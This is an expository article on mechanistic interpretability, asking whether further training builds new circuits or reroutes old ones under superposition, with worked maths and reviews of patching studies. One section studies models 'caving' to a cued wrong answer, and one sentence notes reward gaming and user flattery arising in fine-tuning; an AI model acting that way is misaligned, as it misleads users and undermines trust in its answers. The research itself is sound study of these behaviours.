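# Whether new circuits can be told apart from rerouted ones under superposition

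## Circuits, superposition and what "new" could mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers first pre-train the network on an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. They then train the base model further to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or do some narrower job. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what such networks compute internally, ask whether this later training gives the network a new mechanism or only reroutes it by connecting, strengthening or triggering mechanisms that the base model already had.

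Whether a close comparison of both models could distinguish a new circuit from a rerouted one depends on how networks store information. A network appears to represent far more properties of its input than it has separate places to store them, so the same numbers are used for many purposes at once. This makes it hard to say what it means for the base model to have lacked a mechanism.

### Inside a transformer

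A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input. Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. A typical layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from one token's stream to another's, and an MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The MLP layer multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Its intermediate numbers are called neurons. The heads and MLP layers are the network's components.

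Each component adds its output to the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Any later layer can read what any earlier layer wrote, so multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one gives an effective connection between them, called a virtual weight, however far apart they are. Many neurons share the stream's dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model there are about a hundred neurons per dimension in the layers below, and about as many in the layers above.

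### Features, superposition and interference

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this word is an adjective" or "this text is in Spanish". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction. If the stream holds d numbers, its state is a point in d-dimensional space, and the presence of the feature moves that point in a particular direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), adds the causal condition that pushing the activations in that direction should change the behaviour associated with the property. The survey treats straight directions as a useful approximation, since some features seem to have a curved or otherwise nonlinear shape.

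If the arrows must be exactly perpendicular, d dimensions have room for d features. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using arrows that are only nearly perpendicular. Suppose two arrows of length 1 point in random directions. We can choose the axes so that the first axis lies along one of the arrows, and the overlap between the arrows (their dot product) is then the other arrow's first coordinate. The squares of that arrow's d coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d, and the typical overlap is about 1/√d. In 10,000 dimensions, a realistic size for a large model, the typical overlap is about 0.01. Large overlaps are extremely rare. The chance that two random arrows overlap by more than ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2), so about e^(dε²/4) arrows can fit with no pair overlapping by more than ε. For 10,000 dimensions and an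 ε of 0.1, that is about 70 billion arrows.

The price is interference, the unwanted effect that one feature has on another because their directions overlap. Suppose the activation is a sum of the arrows φ for whichever features are present, with f equal to 1 for a present feature and 0 for an absent one. Measuring feature k along its own arrow then gives

f_k + Σ f_j (φ_j · φ_k), summed over all the other features j.

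The sum is the interference. If s other features are present and the overlaps have random signs, its typical size is √(s/d). In 10,000 dimensions, a hundred features produce an error of about 0.1 against a signal of 1, which a network can tolerate. Five thousand produce an error of about 0.7, which obscures the signal. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the possible features are present on any one input. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) defines a network as representing a feature with interference ε if some fixed read-off direction recovers the feature's value to within ε on every input.

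Superposition matters to the question of new mechanisms because of how it affects changes to weights. A weight matrix acts on the whole stream, so a change that helps the network respond to one arrow also slightly alters its response to every arrow that overlaps it. However, Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis in large language models, and point out that neurons that respond to several unrelated things, the usual evidence for it, can have other causes.

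### Circuits and activation patching

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that suffices to produce a given behaviour. The best-known example completes repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, a small transformer predicts C using two attention heads in different layers. One head writes information about each token into the stream of the next token, so C's stream contains a trace of B. At the final B, the other head, called the induction head, attends to an earlier token whose stream contains that trace, in this case C, and copies it.

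Researchers test claims of this kind with activation patching. They run the network on one input, replace a chosen component's activation with the one it had on a different input, and let the rest of the computation run. The component's effect is the difference between the normal and patched runs in some score, such as the network's preference for the right answer. To check that a proposed circuit is sufficient, they patch everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives, which it seldom does in full. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour, and that networks often have redundant pathways. So a claim that a base model lacked a circuit depends on a cut-off for what counts as having one.

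### Further training, and one example

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the weights to make the network more likely to produce example outputs written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network produces its own attempts, a reward scores them (for a mathematics problem, by checking the answer), and the update makes the rewarded attempts more likely. If no attempt succeeds, the network has almost nothing to learn from.

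Low-rank adapters (LoRA) restrict the changes that either kind of training can make. The developer freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W, so that the network computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have width 8, the developer trains about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Almost every entry of W + BA still differs from W, but the differences span at most eight directions.

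Suppose a model can compute f and g separately, and training then makes it compute g(f(x)). *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) gives an example in which f gives the opposite of an English word and g translates English into Spanish, so f turns "bogus" into "authentic" and g turns "authentic" into "auténtico". A model that can do both steps may still fail to combine them. On a range of such tasks, a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters failed at the combination in 20 to 100 per cent of the cases where it got each step right on its own, depending on the task. Averaged over four of the tasks, the failure rate fell from 72 per cent in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 per cent in the largest.

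The evidence on whether training can close this gap is mixed. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught models a set of string-transforming functions and then applied RL. The models learned combinations they had not seen before and could also handle chains of more than two functions. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had no such effect. The paper counts this as a new skill. In *Select and Improve* (2026), which used arithmetic problems over a finite field, RL extended two-part problems to longer chains only when the earlier SFT had included some two-part examples. Without those examples RL achieved nothing, even though the model had all the individual skills.

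*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile such findings. Qu checks whether a base model can carry out the separate steps, and whether it ever produces a complete solution within a feasible number of attempts. Qu calls a model "composition-limited" if it can do the steps but produces hardly any complete solutions. In experiments on three small models, RL could fail on composition-limited models even when they performed every step reliably, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A modest amount of supervised practice in combining steps was enough for RL to start working.

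All of this concerns what models output, and a new skill may or may not need a new mechanism. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside models that got the combination right and found two kinds of processing. In the antonym task, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word. In a task that maps a film to its director's year of birth, the models produced the year without any detectable trace of the director. Training that closes the gap could therefore produce either kind of processing. A model allowed to write out its working can also write "authentic" and then translate it, with no new internal link between f and g.

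Even the simple picture, in which training connects an existing f to an existing g, assumes that a mechanism can sometimes produce the output directly and at other times feed another high-level mechanism. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), there is no known evidence of such a mechanism. Layer order is another obstacle, because information moves only upwards within a single pass. If g sits below f, it cannot receive f's result, and the network would need a second copy of g above f.

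### Four things that could be new

"New" can apply to a component, to a connection between components, to a feature, or to a connection between features.

SFT and RL create almost no new components or connections in the literal sense. They change the weights of a fixed architecture without adding heads or layers, and a developer can fold a LoRA product back into the matrix it modifies. Since every component writes to a shared stream, every earlier component already has some path to every later one. When researchers call a component or connection new, they mean that it now has a measurable effect on the behaviour and did not before. Components are also awkward units to count in. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and attention heads each respond to several unrelated things, while some representations may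 be spread over several layers.

The feature senses follow what the network represents more closely, but it is hard to say when a network lacks a feature. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random weights allows a good linear read-off of "a and b" for every pair of sparse input features a and b. If being readable were enough, an untrained layer would therefore have a huge number of features. The causal condition rules most of them out, because nothing downstream depends on them.

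Suppose that in the base model, a head in layer 10 writes the opposite of a word and the MLP in layer 20 translates. Training makes the model give opposites in Spanish. The numbers in the last row of the table are invented for illustration.

| What could be new | Base model | Trained model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The head and the MLP layer both work | The same two do the job | Nothing new |
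| Connection between components | Layer 20 already uses this head's output in another task | It uses the output here as well | Rerouting |
| Feature | "Opposite of the word" and "meaning to translate" both exist | Both unchanged | Nothing new |
| Connection between features | Strength 0.01, about what chance overlap produces | Strength 0.6 | New, unless 0.01 already counts as a connection |

The same training run therefore counts as rerouting in one row and, arguably, as new in another. Other runs would split differently across the rows. If g sits too low in the network and training builds a copy of it in layer 30, the circuit gains a component that had no part in translation before, though the features may be the old ones. If layer 20 instead acquires a single feature for "opposite, wanted in Spanish", an old component has gained a new feature.

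### Why it matters, and three views

People who train models want to know whether training adds ability or draws out what was already there, because that affects what they should do next. Qu cites a finding by Yue and colleagues that a base model, given enough attempts, often solves as many problems as its RL-trained successor. This suggests that RL drew out existing ability, and RL suits such cases. When the model lacks the separate steps, Qu recommends training it on more data first to supply them.

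Analysing a large network is slow and expensive, so people who explain models would like an explanation of the base model to still hold after the next round of training. Barez and colleagues caution that an explanation validated at one point in training may fail at another, since the components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists. They also note that many worrying behaviours, such as gaming the reward or flattering the user, arise in fine-tuning, which an explanation of the base model leaves out.

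Few researchers have argued about what counts as a new circuit, so their positions must be inferred partly from how they compare models in practice. One view is that researchers can tell new circuits from rerouted ones by finding the components responsible for a behaviour in both models and checking whether they are the same. Another is that under superposition every feature already has some faint connection to almost every other, so "new" and "strengthened" differ only in degree. A third is that the question has a definite answer once researchers split the weights into vectors called parameter components, only a few of which the network needs on any input, and check whether the trained model needs one that the base model did not have.

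## The view that comparing components tells new circuits from rerouted ones

Further training keeps the architecture, so the third head in layer 21 of the trained model developed from the third head in layer 21 of the base model. Researchers can list the heads and connections that produce a behaviour in each model and compare the lists. On this view, the trained model has gained a circuit only if it depends on parts that did not contribute to the task in the base model.

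Matching lists of components would be weak evidence by themselves, since two lists can agree by chance or because the search method favours certain layers. The best evidence comes from running the base model's circuit inside the trained model, or from copying activations or weights from one model to the other. If the base model's heads can do the trained model's work, it is hard to argue that training built them.

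### Entity tracking and cross-model activation patching

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, applied this approach to entity tracking. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes (for example, "The apple is in Box F") and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". Picking one of the seven objects at random would be right 14 per cent of the time. The base model, Llama-7B, was right 66 per cent of the time, and Vicuna-7B, a version fine-tuned on user conversations, 67 per cent. Two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B (with LoRA) and FLoat-7B (without), reached 82 per cent, although arithmetic has no obvious connection to the task.

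Prakash and colleagues found the base model's circuit with path patching, a form of activation patching that alters what a head sends along one path instead of its whole output. They worked backwards from the answer, first finding the heads that affect it directly, then the heads that affect those. After pruning, 72 heads remained, in four groups. "Structure readers" gather information where the list first mentions the box in question. "Position detectors" use this information to find the correct object's position in the list, "position transmitters" carry that position to the end of the prompt, and "value fetchers" attend to the object at that position and copy it.

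They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, replacing the outputs of all other heads with their averages. The 72 heads scored 65 per cent in Vicuna, 73 per cent in Goat and 72 per cent in FLoat, between 88 and 97 per cent of each full model's score. Random sets of heads scored almost nothing. When the researchers repeated the search from scratch in Goat and FLoat, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72, and the extra heads played the same roles as the originals. They concluded that fine-tuning had enhanced an existing mechanism.

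To find out which step had improved, they introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two inputs. The cross-model version uses two models and one input:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and store the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt, but replace the outputs of the same heads with the stored ones.
3. Let the rest of the base model finish the computation, and record whether it gives the right answer.
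4. Repeat over many prompts and for each group of heads, and compare the base model's accuracy with its usual score and with the fine-tuned model's.

Patching the value fetchers alone lifted Llama-7B to the level of the fine-tuned models. Patching the position transmitters also produced a large gain.

Full recovery from the value fetchers does not mean that training changed those heads. They write the answer more or less directly, so their outputs reflect everything that earlier layers did to find it. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Patching activations between models shows where a signal flows once something has written it, while patching weights is meant to find the source. The position transmitters are better evidence for the view. Their output is useful only if the base model's own value fetchers can use it, so the two models must still encode position in compatible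 ways.

A patched model is also a hybrid that no training run produced, and it can behave unlike either of the models it combines. In one comparison in *Represented but misread* (2026), a base model patched with activations from its SFT successor scored −0.48 on a measure where the SFT model scored −0.04. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) warns that patching can push a network into states it never normally reaches, or open pathways that are normally dormant. An experimenter could then mistake a side effect of the patch for the mechanism that training improved.

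### When the nodes stay and the edges change

The obvious objection to the entity-tracking study is that Llama-7B could already do the task. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose tasks that their base models did badly. They trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on five kinds of mathematical problem. Before training, it scored 18 per cent on addition and subtraction up to 300 and 16 per cent on continuing number sequences. After training with the largest LoRA configuration, those scores rose to 81 and 93 per cent. They ran similar comparisons on two larger models.

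At each of several checkpoints during training, Wang and colleagues scored every edge (a connection from one component to a later one) and kept the top 5 per cent as the circuit. For the scores, they used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, since patching them all individually would be too slow. Across three tasks, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes (the components themselves). They concluded that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by changing edges, whereas Prakash and colleagues had found the old circuit with some additions.

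Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in initial performance and training data. A model that already tracks boxes correctly two times in three has a working mechanism to strengthen, and general training on arithmetic does little to make it form another. A model that gets only one sum in five right has more to change, particularly when it is trained on those sums.

The unit of comparison matters at least as much. Prakash and colleagues compared attention heads and assumed that all the MLP layers took part in both models, so they could not have found a change in which MLP layers the task uses. Wang and colleagues compared edges, the connections between components. A component stays in their circuit as long as one of its edges does, so many edges can change while the list of components stays nearly the same. Their rate adds up the changes between successive checkpoints,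 so an edge that falls below the 5 per cent cut-off and later returns counts twice.

The two studies also measured sameness differently. Prakash and colleagues mostly asked whether the old circuit still works in the trained model, and found that it delivers 89 per cent of Goat's accuracy. If they had instead measured what share of the heads in either circuit belong to both, they would have found about 41 per cent for the same pair of circuits (72 of 175, assuming the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one).

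Some evidence suggests that the edge changes are more than noise. When Wang and colleagues gave extra LoRA capacity to the five layers whose edges had changed most, accuracy on addition and subtraction reached 82.7 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent when they gave the same capacity to five random layers. They also found that the circuit for two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45 shared 69 of its top 100 edges with the combined circuits for addition and multiplication, while the addition and multiplication circuits shared 51 with each other. This is the pattern expected if the two-step circuit largely reuses the one-step circuits, but a combined circuit has an advantage in any such comparison because it draws on both.

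### Old heads that training switches on

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) make the most thorough case for the view in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They studied multiple-choice prompts that contain a cue towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". Models that answer correctly without the cue often switch to B, which the researchers call caving. People often blame caving on the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and the researchers tested whether that training builds the mechanism.

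They used four kinds of cue: a suggested answer, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an earlier example with the wrong label. They reset each head's output to its value without the cue and ranked the heads by how many switched answers this reversed. Resetting the top eight together reversed 92 per cent of held-out switches in Llama-3.1-8B, 85 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69 per cent in Gemma-2-9B, though in Llama a fifth of the "held-out" switches had also been used to select the heads. Resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8 per cent. In a larger Qwen model, resetting the top eight reversed only 44 per cent, because the effect was spread over more heads.

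To test whether assistant training had taught these heads to follow cues, the researchers copied the base model's query and output weights for six of the important heads into the trained model. A head's query weights determine what it attends to, and its output weights determine what it writes. If training had taught the heads to follow cues, the copy should have reduced caving. In Tulu-3-8B, an openly documented model built on the Llama base, the caving rate was 80 per cent before the copy and 81 to 82 per cent after it. In Gemma-2-2b, it went from 100 per cent to between 95 and 99 per cent.

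To test whether this null result arose because copying weights never does much, the researchers copied early layers from the SFT model into the base model. The MLPs of the first two layers alone raised the base model's caving from 21 to 57 per cent, and the first twelve layers raised it to 90 per cent, above the SFT model's own level. They also raised accuracy on questions without a cue from 3 to 72 per cent. So the weights that made the difference were in much earlier layers than the heads that carry out the caving, and they seem to have affected whether the model could answer questions in a chat format at all.

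That explains an apparent contradiction. Base models cave often in plain text, but in chat format four of the six rarely answer correctly, so they have few right answers to abandon. On matched plain-text questions, Llama's base model caved 75 per cent of the time and its assistant version 58 per cent. A researcher who compared the two only in chat format would have concluded that assistant training created the behaviour.

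Very little training is enough to trigger the caving. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base for 50 optimisation steps on about 200 ordinary assistant examples with no cues in them. In chat format, the tuned models caved 86 to 94 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the full SFT model, which was trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting the original eight heads reversed 54 to 73 per cent of the new switches, while resetting random heads reversed at most 3 per cent. Even without training, placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's caving from 22 to 69 per cent.

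Adding a single direction to the activations can do the same. The researchers averaged the difference between the SFT and base models' activations at the point where the answer begins, and added it to the base model at layer 12. The base model then caved on 87 per cent of 120 items not used to compute the direction, compared with 78 per cent for the SFT model and 18 per cent for the base model with a random direction added. But the shifted model was much worse than the SFT model at answering without a cue (40 against 79 per cent), so the direction did not fully reproduce the SFT model's behaviour.

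The later stages of training were harder to explain. Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, another open family, both go through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and then through RL. In 12 of 13 tests, cues raised the probability of the wrong option by more after RL than after DPO, and 11 of these increases were significant after correction. The exception was a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model whose RL update was 45 times smaller than the 8-billion version's.

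Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause by swapping attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each token draws on every other. They ran each checkpoint with the patterns that its counterpart produced on the same prompt, in the six layers just below the heads that attend to the cued letter. With S as the cue's effect, the fraction of the difference that a swap moves is

M = (S_own − S_swapped) / (S_own − S_donor),

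so 0 means that the swap did nothing and 1 that the checkpoint reached the donor's level. M was 0.72 and 0.73 for the two directions in Tulu and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo.

The researchers had written down rules for success in advance, in a log with no external timestamps, and thirteen were not met. Ten of them concern the heads, the layers or the attention to the cue:

| Test | Rule set in advance | Result |
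|---|---|---|
| Scaling attention to match the other checkpoint | M of at least 0.6 in all four cases | 0.51 in one Tulu case |
| Scaling the cue-reading heads alone | Large transfer, well above random heads | 0.36 and 0.37 in OLMo, none in Tulu |
| Scaling one set of layers at a time | At least 0.6 of the whole-network effect | 0.54 in one OLMo case |
| Six middle layers in the base model | Cue effect rises at every step of scaling | Dips at the last step in OLMo |
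| First attention swap | More than twice the strongest control | Failed in Tulu, where two controls reached 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Swap on new cue types | Every control below 0.3 | One Tulu control reached 0.47 |
| One fixed shift in the queries | M of at least 0.3 | 0.23 and 0.24 in OLMo |
| Swapping only the values that heads copy | Little or no effect | 0.38 and 0.33 in Tulu |
| Attention to the cued letter after RL | Clear rise on published cues (t above 2) | t of 1.1 in Tulu |
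| Resetting heads when a user disputes an answer | At least half of reversals undone | 44 per cent in Llama |

The other three failures concerned very strong cues, step-by-step reasoning and models available only through a company's interface.

Gupta and colleagues traced the failed swap control to layer 17, which holds the most important head for producing the caved answer and was in both of the random sets of layers that had worked too well. They then drew twenty new random sets for each family, avoiding the important layers, and none moved as much as 0.3. But they found this explanation on the same items that had exposed the problem, so it is less secure than a prediction.

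The most important failure here is that scaling the cue-reading heads alone reproduced none of RL's effect in Tulu. If RL had simply turned up those heads, scaling them should have reproduced it. The heads existed before RL, but much of the change RL made was in the layers that feed them. Gupta and colleagues accordingly claim only that post-training does not build the circuit they identified. Their evidence also comes mostly from multiple-choice questions. On free-form answers, resetting the heads reversed 16 per cent of switches in Gemma and 7 per cent in Llama, where resetting random heads reversed up to 5 per cent.

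### Counting heads after RL and after SFT

If component lists can show how much of an old circuit survives, they should also show whether some kinds of training preserve more than others. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with SFT to answer science questions, then trained the SFT model further with RL. For each model, they learned a mask that picks out the heads with the most influence on the answers. The SFT model kept about 52 per cent of the 297 heads in the starting model's circuit, and the RL model kept about 68 per cent. They connect this difference with RL's tendency to preserve older skills.

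These percentages should be compared with the overlap expected by chance, because the 297 heads make up more than half of all the heads in the model. The SFT model's circuit had about 265 heads, or 46 per cent of the total, so a random choice of 265 heads would include 46 per cent of the original circuit on average. SFT's 52 per cent is barely better than that, while RL's 68 per cent is well above the 51 per cent expected by chance. Either SFT replaced most of the circuit or the masks are unstable, and to tell which, we would need to know how well two searches on the same unchanged model agree. The RL run also started from the SFT model, so its higher overlap could mean that RL brought back heads that SFT had displaced, but an unstable search could also produce this result.

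Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, make the bolder claim that when models are trained to reason at length, RL makes better use of existing pathways, while SFT and distillation add new ones. They compared circuits in base and trained models and called a head "emergent" if it appeared only in the trained model's circuit. After distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, about two-thirds of the base circuit's heads stayed active and many others joined them. SFT also added heads steadily, and most lasted to the end of training. With GRPO, an RL algorithm that scores several attempts at a problem against one another, a small number of heads came and went as the reward rose and fell.

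Their ablations give this limited support. Switching off emergent heads in a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered its score on a 2024 competition mathematics test from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent, a difference of one problem out of 30. On the 2025 test the fall was larger, from 26.6 to 16.6 per cent. In the 7-billion-parameter version, switching off the emergent heads raised the 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent. Removing about ten SFT heads from another model had a much larger effect, sharply lowering scores on every benchmark, often to near zero.

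These heads are also hard to call new because of how Park and colleagues found each circuit. They contrasted two styles of answer, but reversed the contrast between models. The base model's own style was its normal input and the reasoning style the corrupted one, while for the trained model it was the other way round. A head could therefore enter the list because the input changed, much as cue-following seemed to appear in Gupta and colleagues' models when the prompt changed format. Some emergent heads were also already active in the base model. When Park and colleagues halved the activations of a set of GRPO heads there, the base model's score on the 2024 test fell from 13.3 to 3.3 per cent, while its score on another mathematics benchmark rose from 56 to 63. "Emergent" in this study means that a head's importance crossed a threshold, although the head already existed in the base model and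 had some function there.

### A candidate for a new mechanism

Comparing components would be uninformative if it could only find old circuits, so a more drastic kind of training gives a useful contrast. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, while a masked diffusion model starts from a text with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the words on both sides of each blank. Developers can convert an ordinary model into a diffusion model by further training, which takes much less compute than starting again. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared two ordinary models with their converted versions: Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-Base-7B, and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA-7B.

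For each task, they took 500 examples that both models solved and kept the 1,000 most influential edges in each model. One task was to complete a sentence with the right person's name, which requires only the preceding words. Another, called Countdown, was to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, and planning ahead helps with this. They measured overlap as the number of edges in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

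In the Qwen pair, the overlap was 0.193 for names and 0.008 for Countdown, or roughly 324 and 16 shared edges between lists of 1,000. For Countdown, the average depth of the influential components fell from layer 16.5 to layer 4.8, while for names it stayed in the middle and later layers. When Kong and colleagues disabled the shared edges on the name task, accuracy fell to 28 per cent, but disabling an equal number of unshared edges left it at 92 per cent. The name task therefore depended mainly on the old connections that survived. Disabling the early-layer structures reduced performance on Countdown far more than disabling random or later ones.

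This is the best candidate here for a real change of mechanism. The conversion also adds connections, since tokens can now draw on later tokens, which they can't do in an ordinary model. But overlap alone does not sort the tasks neatly. Filling in a missing phrase, which needs context from both sides, had a higher overlap in the Qwen pair (0.225) than the name task did. The move to early layers is a more consistent sign, since it appeared in both pairs for both tasks that need the whole text. Kong and colleagues also stress that their 1,000 edges summarise the most influential connections and are not complete circuits, so they have not ruled out an older Countdown circuit that survives with less influence.

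### The same head with different features

All these comparisons treat a head or an edge as one thing, and under superposition it may be many. The edge scores that Wang, Park and Kong and their colleagues used show the problem. In simplified form, the score of an edge is a dot product, z · g, where z is the change in the sending component's output between two inputs and g measures how sensitive the result is to the receiving component's input. If z is a sum of feature arrows φ with strengths a, and g a sum of arrows ψ with strengths b, then

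z · g = Σ a_i b_j (φ_i · ψ_j), summed over every pair of features i and j.

An edge's score is therefore the sum of the contributions from every pair of features the edge connects. Suppose that before training, a head passes an object's position in a list to a later head, and this contributes 0.3 to the score. After training, it instead passes on which object the user mentioned last, which also contributes 0.3. The score is unchanged even though the edge now connects different features.

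Prakash and colleagues' role tests partly address this problem. They swapped in activations from prompts that differed in the object, the box label or the position, so they would have noticed if a group of heads had switched from carrying positions to carrying labels, but not if a feature they did not test for had changed. Copying weights does not remove the problem either, because a head with identical weights in both models still reads what earlier layers write to the stream. Gupta and colleagues found that RL had much of its effect in the layers below their cue-reading heads.

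Two results suggest that such changes do happen. In Kong and colleagues' name task, Qwen and Dream shared many influential connections, but the strongest components in Qwen pointed towards people's names, such as "Dan" and "Ben", while those in Dream often pointed towards other proper nouns, such as "Kremlin". *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested directions within one layer. Its base model scored 36.3 per cent. Carrying over the fine-tuned model's position in a Fourier plane (a pair of directions in which values lie around a circle) raised the score only to 37.3 per cent, while carrying over a small set of directions in which the two models' activations differed raised it to 73.0 per cent. Sixteen such directions were enough to recover 91 to 94 per cent of the fine-tuned model's performance. Patching the whole layer would have transferred the gain without showing which directions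 carried it.

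## The view that superposition leaves only differences of degree

An edge between two components carries contributions from many pairs of features, so the natural remedy is to compare the connections between features instead. The second view is that under superposition this comparison can't tell new circuits from rerouted ones either, because almost every pair of features already has a weak connection that training can only strengthen or weaken. None of the researchers below defends this view outright. It is an inference from their findings about weights in superposition, some of which count against it.

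### Every pair of features has some connection

Suppose a matrix W reads the residual stream at one point and writes to it at another. Let f_i be the direction of an input feature and g_j the direction of an output feature, both of length 1. The virtual weight from i to j is

V_ij = g_j · W f_i,

which is how much of feature j comes out when one unit of feature i goes in. If several matrices lie between the two features, W is their product.

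The simplest way to store a connection from input feature 1 to output feature 1 is the outer product W = g_1 f_1ᵀ. This matrix measures how much of f_1 is in the stream and writes that much of g_1. Its virtual weights are

V_ij = (g_j · g_1)(f_1 · f_i).

A stored connection produces a weight of 1 between its intended pair of features. For any other pair, the weight is zero only if one of the overlaps with the intended features is exactly zero, which almost never happens in superposition. With random directions in d dimensions, the weight is about 1/√d for a pair that shares one feature with the stored connection and about 1/d for a pair that shares none.

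These weights are tiny, but they add up. The following numbers come from a calculation with random directions, not from a published experiment. Take d = 1,000, with 10,000 input features, 10,000 output features and 10,000 stored connections of strength 1, one from each input feature to its own output feature. An unstored pair collects about 10,000 contributions of typical size 0.001 with random signs, which add up to about 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1. Two larger contributions, from the stored connections that involve one of its features, bring the typical size to 0.11. If the weights of the 100 million pairs follow a bell curve with that spread, a researcher who calls every weight above some cut-off a connection will find:

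| Cut-off | Unstored pairs above it | Stored connections above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 18 million | All 10,000 |
| 0.3 | About 300,000 | All 10,000 |
| 0.5 | About 250 | All 10,000 |
| 0.7 | None | About 9,990 |

Suppose training raises the weight of one unstored pair from 0.1 to 1, for example by adding 0.9 g_j f_iᵀ to W. Arithmetically, training strengthened an existing connection tenfold. But 18 million other pairs had a weight of at least 0.1 by accident. If the pair had started at −0.1, we would have to say that training reversed a connection, which seems a strange description of the same kind of learning. The connection counts as new with a cut-off of 0.5 and as old with a cut-off of 0.05.

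A cut-off of about 0.6 would separate stored from unstored pairs almost perfectly in this example, but that is weak evidence against the view, because the example is uncrowded and every stored connection has the same strength. If each feature takes part in four stored connections instead of one, the typical accidental weight doubles to about 0.2, and roughly a million unstored pairs exceed 0.5, compared with 40,000 stored pairs.

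W has a million entries and there are 100 million virtual weights, so training can set at most one in a hundred of them independently, and those determine the rest. Most of the faint connections must therefore be side effects of setting other weights.

A faint connection may also have no effect. If a later layer ignores anything below 0.5, a weight of 0.1 does nothing when feature i is present alone. Networks that compute in superposition over many layers would benefit from such thresholds, because interference would otherwise grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues design "error correction" layers for this purpose, and point to weak evidence of them in GPT-2 small, whose outputs barely change after small changes to its activations. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites later experiments that suggest error correction for individual features in large language models. With a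 threshold, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 can take a connection from no effect to some effect. But the threshold applies to the total, so five accidental weights of 0.1 can reach it when their features are present together. The faint connection then has an effect on a few inputs, and its difference from a strong one is again a difference of degree.

### Interference weights in trained networks

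Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied accidental connections of this kind in small trained networks. One network squeezed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them, computing

x′ = ReLU(WᵀW x + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. WᵀW is the matrix of virtual weights. The network only has to copy each feature, so without superposition the off-diagonal entries would serve no purpose, but the trained network had many that were not zero. When the researchers trained a second network from a different random start, the weights that copy features were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one bore no relation to those in the other.

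We could therefore recognise a real connection by whether it recurs across training runs, rather than by its size. This doesn't help much in comparing a base model with its trained successor, because the successor starts from the base model's weights and so begins with the same accidental connections.

In this first network, a weight's size was a good guide to whether it was real or came from interference. But Olah and colleagues had seen the two kinds of weight overlap in size for a single feature in a language model, so they built a harder toy model. It had to imitate a larger network with randomly chosen connections, using 16 dimensions for 128 features. Its real and interference weights also overlapped, so no cut-off on size could separate them. The researchers present these results as preliminary and ask readers to treat them like remarks at a lab meeting.

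They discuss two definitions of an interference weight. One counts as interference any difference between the network's virtual weights and those of an ideal network without superposition. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) assumes a similar ideal, a larger "virtual" set of weights in which each row serves exactly one feature. Nobody knows the ideal weights for a real language model. The other definition is easier to apply. It counts a virtual weight as interference if removing it doesn't raise the model's loss (its average prediction error).

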